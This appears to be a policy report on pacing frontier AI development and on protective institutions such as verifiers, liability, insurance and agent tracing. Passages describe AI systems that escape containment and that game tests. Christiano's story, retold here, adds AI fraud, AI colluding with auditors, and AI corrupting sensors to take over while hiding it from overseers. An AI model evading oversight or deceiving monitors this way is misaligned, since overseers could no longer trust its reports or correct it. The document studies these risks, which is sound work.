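On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, expressed support the same day.

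Six days later, four consumers sued all four companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown makes their AI subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

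The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). But the companies are unlikely to get an exemption soon. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). From the other side, Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington leads (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

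The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that delays a dangerous capability can also protect the leaders from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. As a safeguard, the agreement could restrict only research on more capable models and leave companies free to compete on price and for customers. A public body could also write the terms.

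The other problem is that companies may cheat. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that almost any limit needs this, even one that doesn't restrict computing power, because a company could do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. The auditors would need to know what the machines were being used for, but little about how any AI system works internally.

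The race model gives some reason to be careful about who sees these reports, because its teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. A company could learn from a detailed disclosure that a rival was close behind it. An agreement requires proof of how companies behave, which an auditor can provide without publishing how capable an unreleased model is. Amodei's evaluators could do the same while working alongside a company's staff, as some bank supervisors do at banks.

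Leakage depends on which firms stay out of the agreement. In the earlier example of ten firms that each have a 30% chance of taking a dangerous step, an agreement that stopped four of them would lower the overall risk only from 97% to 88%. If only six firms could take the step, the same agreement would lower the risk from 88% to 51%. An agreement among the leading firms therefore reduces risk most while few other firms can match their capabilities. The agreement would be failing if outsiders' models caught up with the members' models, or if auditors found that the members were gradually increasing their research compute.

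### When one company slows down

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No rival appears to have announced a matching pause. The next delay by a major competitor came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision.

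The pause is weak evidence about leakage, because eleven days is short compared with the months it takes to develop a leading model, and nobody outside the companies can see whether rivals put more compute into research during it. The pause was also an agent-specific intervention, since OpenAI was repairing its own containment, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause does count against the strongest claim about competitive pressure, that no leading company can stop at all.

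Anthropic's steps are a better test because the company meant them as an example to others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

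Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, which suggests that investors didn't punish its restraint. One morning's price can't settle the question, particularly because the same announcement proposed laws that might also restrain Anthropic's competitors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the length of Anthropic's wait as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei recommends that the law require 60–90 days, but Anthropic is waiting 14.

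Amodei's answer to this pressure is a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always soon take more interest in the practice. This would be a control loop that rewards caution. The evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, but the waiting period offers a clear test. If the loop is strong, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should adopt something similar within months. Amodei also admits that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

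### Legal limits on every developer

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law can require companies to meet a safety standard. In the race model, it would set a minimum safety level for every team, so that none could gain by going below it. Companies following a law also don't have to reach an agreement with each other, which avoids most of the antitrust problem.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block the release or training of a model whose safety hadn't kept pace with its capabilities. The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one.

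These rules differ in how much a regulator must know about particular AI systems. A regulator enforcing a waiting period needs to know when a company finished training a model and what the company then used it for. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train needs a reliable way to measure danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving governments the power to block models but thinks disputes over judgement are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland and his colleagues would rather limit compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company use no more than 15% of its compute for capability research.

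The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. The estimates use different milestones and come from the group's own forecasting model, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research |
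| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on capability research, from January 2027 | About a year, to very rapid self-improvement |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because other research continues in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also finds the 14-day wait hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which would bring the total delay to 84 days. The value of a few months' delay depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small.

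Critics also worry about losing the benefits of competition, such as cheaper services and earlier cures. A cap on research doesn't have to reduce current services. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. People would be able to use today's models more but would wait longer for better ones, and the delay would harm patients whose treatment depends on a more capable model.

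Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recommends nearly the opposite. In Gan's economic model, a regulator can shift compute to safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed risk of development at full speed. Also cutting capability research lowers the resulting risk by at most one more percentage point. The disagreement probably arises because Gan's regulator must reach every capability milestone by a deadline, which limits what a slowdown could achieve, whereas Larsen and Dean want to delay the milestones as long as they can.

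### Exemptions, loopholes and regulatory capture

The heads of rival companies supported the September call, but President Trump rejected it. David Sacks, who advises him on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The prospects may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

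Whether the charge is fair depends on the details of the rule. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. A waiting period sets the leader back at least as much as its rivals, because the leader has the best model and can't use it for research during the wait. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies near the frontier, which would exempt most newcomers until they become serious competitors.

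But exempting small companies gives large ones somewhere to move the work. A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, illustrates the difficulty. It would combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period from April 2027, though it doesn't yet specify either number. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they identify several ways around it:

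- The limits don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. Smaller models are improving quickly, so a company could use them for the restricted research.
- A startup could do the research with a large developer's model, and the results could find their way back to that developer.
- Independent auditors wouldn't have to check the compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

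The first two are leakage within one state, without any company moving abroad. Removing the exemptions would reduce this leakage but make the law harder on newcomers, so a legislator can't fully satisfy both objections. One compromise would be to exempt small companies that work independently but count any research they do for a large developer towards that developer's limit. If the limits were failing, companies would report compliance while their models improved as fast as before.

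### Liability and taxes

Sacks would rather rely on lawsuits to keep developers in check than require government approval of their models, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe has already chosen strict product liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. Its new rules apply from 9 December 2026.

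Liability makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it. Adding this to the race model gives an idea of how large the payment must be. In the case with four teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, suppose that a winner who causes a disaster must pay L, measured in units of the value of success. The safety level becomes

s = (L + (1 + L)/4)/(1 + L)

With no liability, the risk is 75%. If the winner must pay as much as success would have been worth (L = 1), the risk falls to 25%, and at L = 3 it falls to zero. But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets cover only a tenth of the value of success, the risk is still 66%. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't affect the risk of extinction.

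Lawsuits are therefore more useful against smaller harms, though a company that becomes more careful to avoid these may also avoid some larger ones. A court doesn't need to understand any AI system in advance, but it must trace the damage to someone afterwards. That would be hard in an accident like the 2010 flash crash, where algorithms from many firms interacted. Product liability also applies mainly to what a company sells, so it puts little pressure on a developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what the waiting period covers.

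A tax on compute used for capability research would avoid some of these problems, because the company pays before anything goes wrong. The tax would need the same audited compute figures as a cap. A company with an especially valuable project could pay to continue, but the government would have to guess what tax rate would slow the race. If one country taxed research and its neighbours didn't, some of the research would move. Liability is harder to avoid by moving when it depends on where a company sells its product, since a developer that moves its headquarters out of Europe is still subject to European rules if it sells there.

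Failure would be easy to recognise in both cases, because companies would pay the damages or the tax as an ordinary business cost and keep the same release schedule.

### Agreements between states

National limits leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than 6–12 months, so a one-year slowdown could eliminate it. This is why he combines slower development with tighter controls on chip exports.

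Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the US lead in months is misleading, because the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, the speed of progress depends more on compute. If US companies devoted 15% of their compute to capability research and Chinese companies devoted 64%, the United States would still have about twice as much research compute. But if five equal companies split the US total while China pooled its own, each US company would have less than half as much as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

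A US slowdown might also slow China directly, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). This is an example of negative leakage, where restraint at one company reduces risk at another. The effect would fade as Chinese researchers relied more on their own work.

An agreement between states could close the remaining gap and reduce the enmity that drives the race. In the model with public capabilities, halving enmity among four teams lowers the risk from 80% to 61%. The United States and China have taken a small step by establishing a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China, to show that it is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian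 state might build powerful AI first.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a broader declaration, shows how weak an agreement can be when the main rivals are absent. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

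The Paris Call therefore barely changes the control loop, since a signatory can develop AI as fast as before and a rival that hasn't signed gives up nothing. Its most useful part may be the alerts, which could warn other developers of a danger before they recreate it. Hiding a serious incident would also clearly break a company's promise, whereas a company that skips outside testing can always say that the testing wasn't appropriate.

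A treaty that limited research would need a much clearer test of compliance. Inspectors would have to count the chips in large data centres and check how the owners used them, though they wouldn't need to understand the models. They would also look for undeclared data centres, smuggled chips and models that improved faster than the declared compute could explain. Each government would need to trust the inspectors to catch cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

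## Protective processes that work whichever AI systems are in use

A funder who can't slow the AI race can still build institutions that protect people while it continues. These institutions are especially useful if they require little knowledge of particular AI systems, because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consulting firms, for example, most of the ethics gap between teams and single agents disappeared with a newer Claude model, so a remedy designed for the older model would have had little left to fix.

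The proposals for AI remain useful when the systems change, but they still require some knowledge of what causes harm. A restaurant inspector, similarly, can work with any menu but has to know which bacteria make people ill. The proposals differ in how much knowledge of the AI systems they require, and in whether a control loop sustains them.

### Regulatory markets

Governments have far less money and expertise for regulating AI than companies have for building it. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments make regulation a business, so that it attracts investors and engineers. With self-driving cars, it would work like this:

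1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator decides how to reach the target. It might analyse driving data for risky behaviour, and it can demand changes or impose fines.
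5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that misses the target.

The government controls the regulators through the threat in step 5. A new car company has to hire a regulator too, so the scheme doesn't depend on who makes the cars. The government might have to supervise 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The scheme suits car accidents because they happen often enough to be counted. The government can't license a regulator based on its record of preventing extinction, so for catastrophic risk it would have to set a substitute target, such as the number of near misses or the results of safety tests. Choosing a good substitute requires some knowledge of how AI systems fail.

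A private regulator also has a reason to go easy on the companies that pay it. Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the organisations whose bonds they rated. Governments relied on the ratings in their own rules, but did little to supervise the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. In 2008, whole classes of securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight.

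Medical devices are a more hopeful example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private auditor, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor's work. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This shows that companies will use such a market, though not that it makes devices safer. Involving several governments makes capture harder, because an auditor that wins over one still has to satisfy the others.

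### How to pay a regulator

The government could reduce regulators' temptation to be lenient by paying them itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour.

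In the model, good testing costs a regulator 1 unit per company, while poor testing costs nothing and catches no unsafe companies. Companies can see which kind of testing they face before they decide how safe to be. Suppose the payment is 2 units and good testing leads every company to behave safely. Under the bounty scheme, a good regulator then has no unsafe companies to catch and loses 1 unit per company. A lazy regulator breaks even, so regulators choose poor testing and companies choose to be unsafe.

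Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator earns 2 − 1 = 1. A lazy one earns 2 if the government doesn't notice what it missed. If the government notices with probability q, the lazy regulator earns 2(1 − q) on average, so good testing pays better only when q is above one half. For a payment of g units, the condition is

q > 1/g

A larger payment can make up for weaker government checks, but no payment works if the government never checks. Bova and colleagues also conclude that the government must keep its own strong capacity to monitor the market. They warn that generous payments can slow companies unnecessarily if the technology turns out to be fairly safe.

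Clark and Hadfield model a market with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but they admit that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, so the proposal may be better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI than to the few that develop it.

### The first laws on independent verifiers

Several US states have begun to build parts of this market. The table uses the survey in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

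| Law or bill | Status | Must developers take part? | Who approves the verifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | A state department, which can choose up to five for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, the largest frontier developers, twice a year | US Department of Commerce |

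The federal bill requires developers to take part and names a body to approve the verifiers. None of the three state laws does both. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and letting the government revoke their licences, but wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

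California's law does give developers a mild incentive to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can take an audit into account, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The law lets a verifier charge the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). But a company that dislikes this year's result can hire a different verifier next year, which is how competition lowered the standard of credit ratings. Kalkar and colleagues would use a fund to pay verifiers, so that companies don't pay them directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits.

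Independence is also expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the AI usage alone cost $400,000 and that OpenAI paid for the credits. A funder could support independence fairly directly by paying such bills instead.

Verification still needs a lot of information about particular systems. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should cover only one version of a system in one setting, and that verifiers must reassess the system after an update. A verification institution can therefore keep operating as models change, but it has to issue new certificates. Verifiers also need documents, logs and interviews with staff, which developers have often withheld. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to be an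 official result, so that a company can't improve its grade by withholding information.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could protect AI companies more than people. Signs of this would include companies changing verifiers after bad results, a regulator that never withdraws a licence, and certified AI systems that cause as many incidents as uncertified ones.

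### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few disasters. Social scientists have studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to find out how, and call them high-reliability organisations. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it should together meet the same standard. Researchers usually describe five habits:

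- Staff treat a near miss as evidence of a problem, not as proof that the safeguards work.
- They distrust simple explanations of what went wrong.
- They pay close attention to what is happening on the front line.
- They practise recovering from failures they did not foresee.
- In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause after a research model gained limited internet access is an example of the first habit. The habits don't depend on how a model works, though staff must know enough about its normal behaviour to recognise a near miss.

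Aircraft carriers do well on the swap test. Sailors constantly come and go, but the ship keeps operating safely because each new arrival learns the same routines. However, researchers chose to study these organisations because they had good safety records. To show that the routines cause safety, they would also have to look for organisations that had the same routines and failed anyway.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents also suggests a limit. When a system's parts are tightly coupled, a failure can spread before anyone understands it, however diligent the staff. Critch adds in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that tight coupling can itself be a RAAP, because engineers often patch one tight connection by adding another. A company that connects hundreds of AI agents to its payments, stock and suppliers may therefore need to build in gaps,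 such as a delay before large payments go through.

Commercial pressure is another difficulty. Unlike an aircraft carrier that cancels a flight, a manufacturer that delivers an aircraft late can lose customers. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, employees had noticed safety problems with the plane's software, and managers discouraged them from reporting the problems, according to press accounts that Clark and Hadfield cite. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its oversight to Boeing and other manufacturers. A government review found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people working on the regulator's behalf, had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

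A company's good safety habits need outside protection, such as inspectors who can delay a launch. The habits are probably weakening if near-miss reports fall while the company runs more AI agents, or if managers overrule safety staff more often as a release date approaches.

### Tracing AI agents and reporting incidents

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may not know whose agent it was. Without that information, nobody can shut the agent down, claim damages or warn others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for ways to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. It also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

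A system could work in four steps. A company registers its agent and receives a digital credential that links the agent to a legally responsible owner. Banks, websites and other agents check the credential before dealing with the agent, and keep a record. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the records to the owner. The owner reports the incident to a shared body, which warns everyone running similar agents.

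Registering agents requires information about who runs an agent and what it did, but almost nothing about the underlying model. An agent can't open an account without a credential, so its owner has a reason to register it. That incentive fails if enough services accept anonymous agents to win their business. Thieves can also steal credentials, and anyone can run a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

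Aviation offers a possible model for getting people to report their own mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties. Without such protection, an AI company that fears lawsuits or losing customers would have similar reasons to stay silent.

A reporting system is hard to judge by the number of reports, because a fall could mean greater safety or more concealment. Comparing companies' reports with an independent list of incidents can help distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies report 40 incidents in a year and outside researchers independently find 20, including 10 that the companies reported. The companies reported half of the incidents that the researchers found, so the estimated total is 40 × 20/10 = 80. The next year, companies report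 only 20 incidents, including 5 of the 20 that researchers find. The estimated total is again 20 × 20/5 = 80, so safety has not improved and companies are reporting a quarter of incidents instead of half.

The estimate is too low if conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists. Even so, a funder could pay for the independent list quite cheaply, which would give the reporting system a check that companies don't control.

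### Which controls one company can apply

Some protections need only one organisation to act, and others need many. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, sorts the ways of using agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
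|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A hospital's own scheduling agents | The organisation that runs them all |
| Federated governance | Many companies' agents trading on one marketplace | The members, under rules they have agreed |
| Open environments | Agents that meet strangers' agents on the internet | No single body, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action |

The clinic agents in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues belong to the first tier, and a few extra instructions fixed most of their failures. The same instructions would not have helped with other people's agents. In open environments, large populations of agents can produce failures even if each owner follows its own rules.

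Outside funding is more likely to make a difference for an internet-wide identity system than for a company's controls on its own agents. A company can already pay for those controls and gets much of the benefit, but no company benefits enough from such an identity system to pay for it alone. However, the evidence for internet-wide systems is weaker. Casper and Mindermann list ten principles for managing agents, including limited permissions and human oversight, and say that practices for multi-agent systems are among the least developed.

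Even controls for the higher tiers can depend on particular models. Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. For example, a monitor that reads agents' messages works only while people can understand them. A funder should ask which of these properties a control relies on, and treat it as a warning sign if any of them disappears.

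### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can set safety conditions, inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. If a government required companies that run powerful agents to buy insurance, every new company would face the same conditions.

Suppose an insured company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, for an average loss of $10 million a year. A safety measure costs $3 million a year and halves the chance, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year less. If the insurer passes all of this on as a discount, the company gains $2 million a year by adopting the measure. But if the insurer can't tell which customers have adopted the measure, it can't offer the discount, and customers have no financial reason to adopt it.

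Insurers need to know which measures reduce losses, but not why they work, which is an advantage when AI systems are opaque. Car insurers, for example, learned by counting claims that young drivers have more accidents. This method requires many similar incidents, though, and a new AI model may behave differently from the models behind past claims. Incident reports and independent verification would give insurers better data.

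AI also threatens the main principle of insurance, that most customers won't have a disaster at the same time. Imagine an insurer with ten customers like this one and enough money to pay two claims. If accidents are independent, the chance of more than two in a year is about 0.09%. If all ten customers use the same model and a single flaw makes them all fail together, the insurer has a 2% chance of facing ten claims. The average loss is the same in both cases, but bankruptcy is more than 20 times as likely in the second.

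An insurer needs to know at least which of its customers use the same model. It can then limit how many of those customers it covers, which would encourage companies to use a wider variety of systems. But insurance, like liability, mainly affects disasters smaller than extinction. Insurance would be failing if careful and careless companies paid the same premium, or if insurers excluded the most dangerous uses and companies went ahead with those uses uninsured.

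### Industries that need healthy people

Critch's plan works through the economy instead of rules. In the 2024 post where he forecast a gradual loss of control, he said he works on AI for health care to strengthen industries that depend on human health. In the Production Web, companies eventually lose any commercial reason to keep people alive, but hospitals, drug companies and food producers would still have one. If they adopted AI early and stayed rich and powerful, they could oppose pollution or resource use that threatened their customers.

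This process would work without any method for looking inside an AI system, provided the industry's income continues to depend on living people. Ordinary profit would be the control loop, and it would continue to operate if new companies replaced the existing ones, because new hospitals would also depend on patients for income.

There is little direct evidence that the plan would work. Health care already makes up nearly a fifth of the US economy, yet pollution still makes people ill. A health company can also earn more from treating a disease than from preventing its cause. And the industry depends on patients who can pay, so if AI took over most paid work, it could weaken just when people needed its protection.

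Critch's plan might work in a gradual transition but be too weak in a fast one, because industries that depend on people could become a much smaller part of the economy. Suppose they start at 20%. If the rest of the economy grows 1% a year faster than they do, their share is still 17% after 20 years, but if it grows 10% a year faster, their share falls to under 4%. Two warning signs would be a fall in that share and health companies earning more from AI developers, for example by selling them data or computing facilities, than from patients.

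### When oversight stops working

All of these institutions face the pressures they are supposed to resist. A country trying to attract AI companies, as in version 1c of the Production Web, could license lenient verifiers or drop compulsory insurance. AI may also do much of the institutions' work. Clark and Hadfield think regulators will almost certainly need AI to monitor AI. Casper and Mindermann report that developers already use AI to oversee their own systems, which can make that oversight hard for people to verify.

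AI systems may also learn to satisfy the measures without being safe. Clark and Hadfield recall the diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and changed the engine's performance to pass it. Casper and Mindermann want evaluations that still work when a model can detect the test.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes where this could lead. AI systems come to run factories, investment funds and armies, and their work becomes too complicated for people to judge except by results. The early failures are visible. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting communications so that everything seems fine.

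In the story, people respond sensibly. They penalise systems for frauds that come to light later, add cameras and satellites, and audit the auditors. When drones begin to threaten cities with theft, kidnapping and extortion, new rules make each attack traceable to someone who is liable for it, and the attacks stop. These rules are close to the tracing system that Casper and Mindermann want.

But AI systems maintain these protections, which people gradually lose the ability to understand. Each repair removes failures that the sensors can detect, so the remaining danger is a failure that corrupts all the sensors at once. Eventually the machines cause one. They take over the data centres, stop anyone who tries to intervene, and replace the incoming data with good news, so no report shows that people are dead or powerless.

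Adding more sensors doesn't solve this. If each check misses 10% of failures, three independent checks together miss only 0.1%. But if 1% of failures can get past every such check, three checks miss about 1.1%, and six still miss about 1.0%. Adding a different kind of check, such as having people visit a factory and take a machine apart, would help more. In the story, people try this too, but they can't tell what the machine is for.

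Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder, that society handles AI more competently and that the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He thought that in a less competent world, fraud and theft by AI might overwhelm the institutions much earlier. That possibility strengthens the case for better institutions, even if they can't last forever.

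### What temporary protection is worth

Christiano also thought a slower transition would be significantly less dangerous, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Protection that eventually fails can provide some of that time. It can also prevent ordinary disasters in the meantime, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, according to Casper and Mindermann.

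Suppose AI poses a 2% risk of catastrophe each year for 20 years, and a protective process halves this risk for the first ten years and then stops working. The process's value depends on whether researchers find a lasting solution within those ten years.

| | Total risk with no lasting solution | Total risk with a lasting solution after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 33.2% | 18.3% |
| Risk halved for ten years | 26.1% | 9.6% |

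The protection lowers the risk by 7 to 9 percentage points in either case, even though it fails halfway through. But it could do harm if it made people complacent. If developers who passed every audit stopped looking for a lasting solution, the total risk would be 26.1%, compared with 18.3% without the audits. A funder can watch for this by checking whether companies cut their alignment research after earning a certificate.

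## Calculating the cost-effectiveness of one intervention

A web search found no published cost-effectiveness estimate, under that name, for any intervention against robust agent-agnostic processes. Estimates of similar work may exist under other names, but a funder who wants a figure will probably have to build it. The two usual ways are to judge the whole problem by its scale, neglectedness and tractability, or to estimate a particular project's cost per basis point of risk removed.

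### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go into it, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. Many donors give each a score and add up the scores, but it is clearer to treat them as quantities and multiply:

risk removed = size of the problem × fraction solved by 1% more resources × percentage increase in resources

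Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful processes contribute 7 percentage points (700 basis points) of risk, that the world spends $100 million a year on reducing it, and that 1% more money would solve 0.005% of the problem. A $10 million grant would increase resources by 10%, so it would reduce the risk by 700 × 0.005% × 10 = 0.35 basis points.

If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same grant would remove only 0.035 basis points. The answer therefore depends on what counts as existing spending, which is hard to decide here. Competition regulators, arms control diplomats and safety inspectors all work on processes of this kind without using Critch's term. Counting only people who use the term would make the field look almost empty. A field can also be empty because people tried the obvious ideas and gave up.

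This method is reasonable for a first choice between broad problems. It is less useful for choosing between two bills, because it treats every dollar in the field as equally well spent and includes leakage in tractability instead of estimating it separately.

### A formula for one project

The following formula, devised for this report, has a separate term for each of the earlier steps:

risk removed = total risk × share through the process × proportional cut if it works × chance the money makes it work × (1 − leakage)

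Consider a $10 million campaign for a law that would slow an AI race. All the inputs are illustrative:

- The total risk from AI is 10%.
- Stopping the process would remove 70% of that risk, as in the earlier example of overlapping failures.
- The law would cut the risk from the process by 5% if it worked and nobody evaded it.
- The campaign raises the chance of getting a working law by 2 percentage points.
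- Leakage is 50%, because some of the dangerous work moves to companies that the law doesn't reach.

The result is

0.10 × 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.000035

or 0.35 basis points. Dividing $10 million by 0.35 gives about $29 million per basis point. If leakage is 90%, the campaign removes only 0.07 basis points, at about $143 million each.

A basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. At $29 million per basis point, preventing one expected death costs about $36. The best global health charities need very roughly $5,000 to save a life, so the campaign would match them even at $4 billion per basis point. A result this favorable is a reason to distrust the inputs, since multiplying five optimistic guesses together can make almost any intervention look cost-effective.

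### Which inputs matter most

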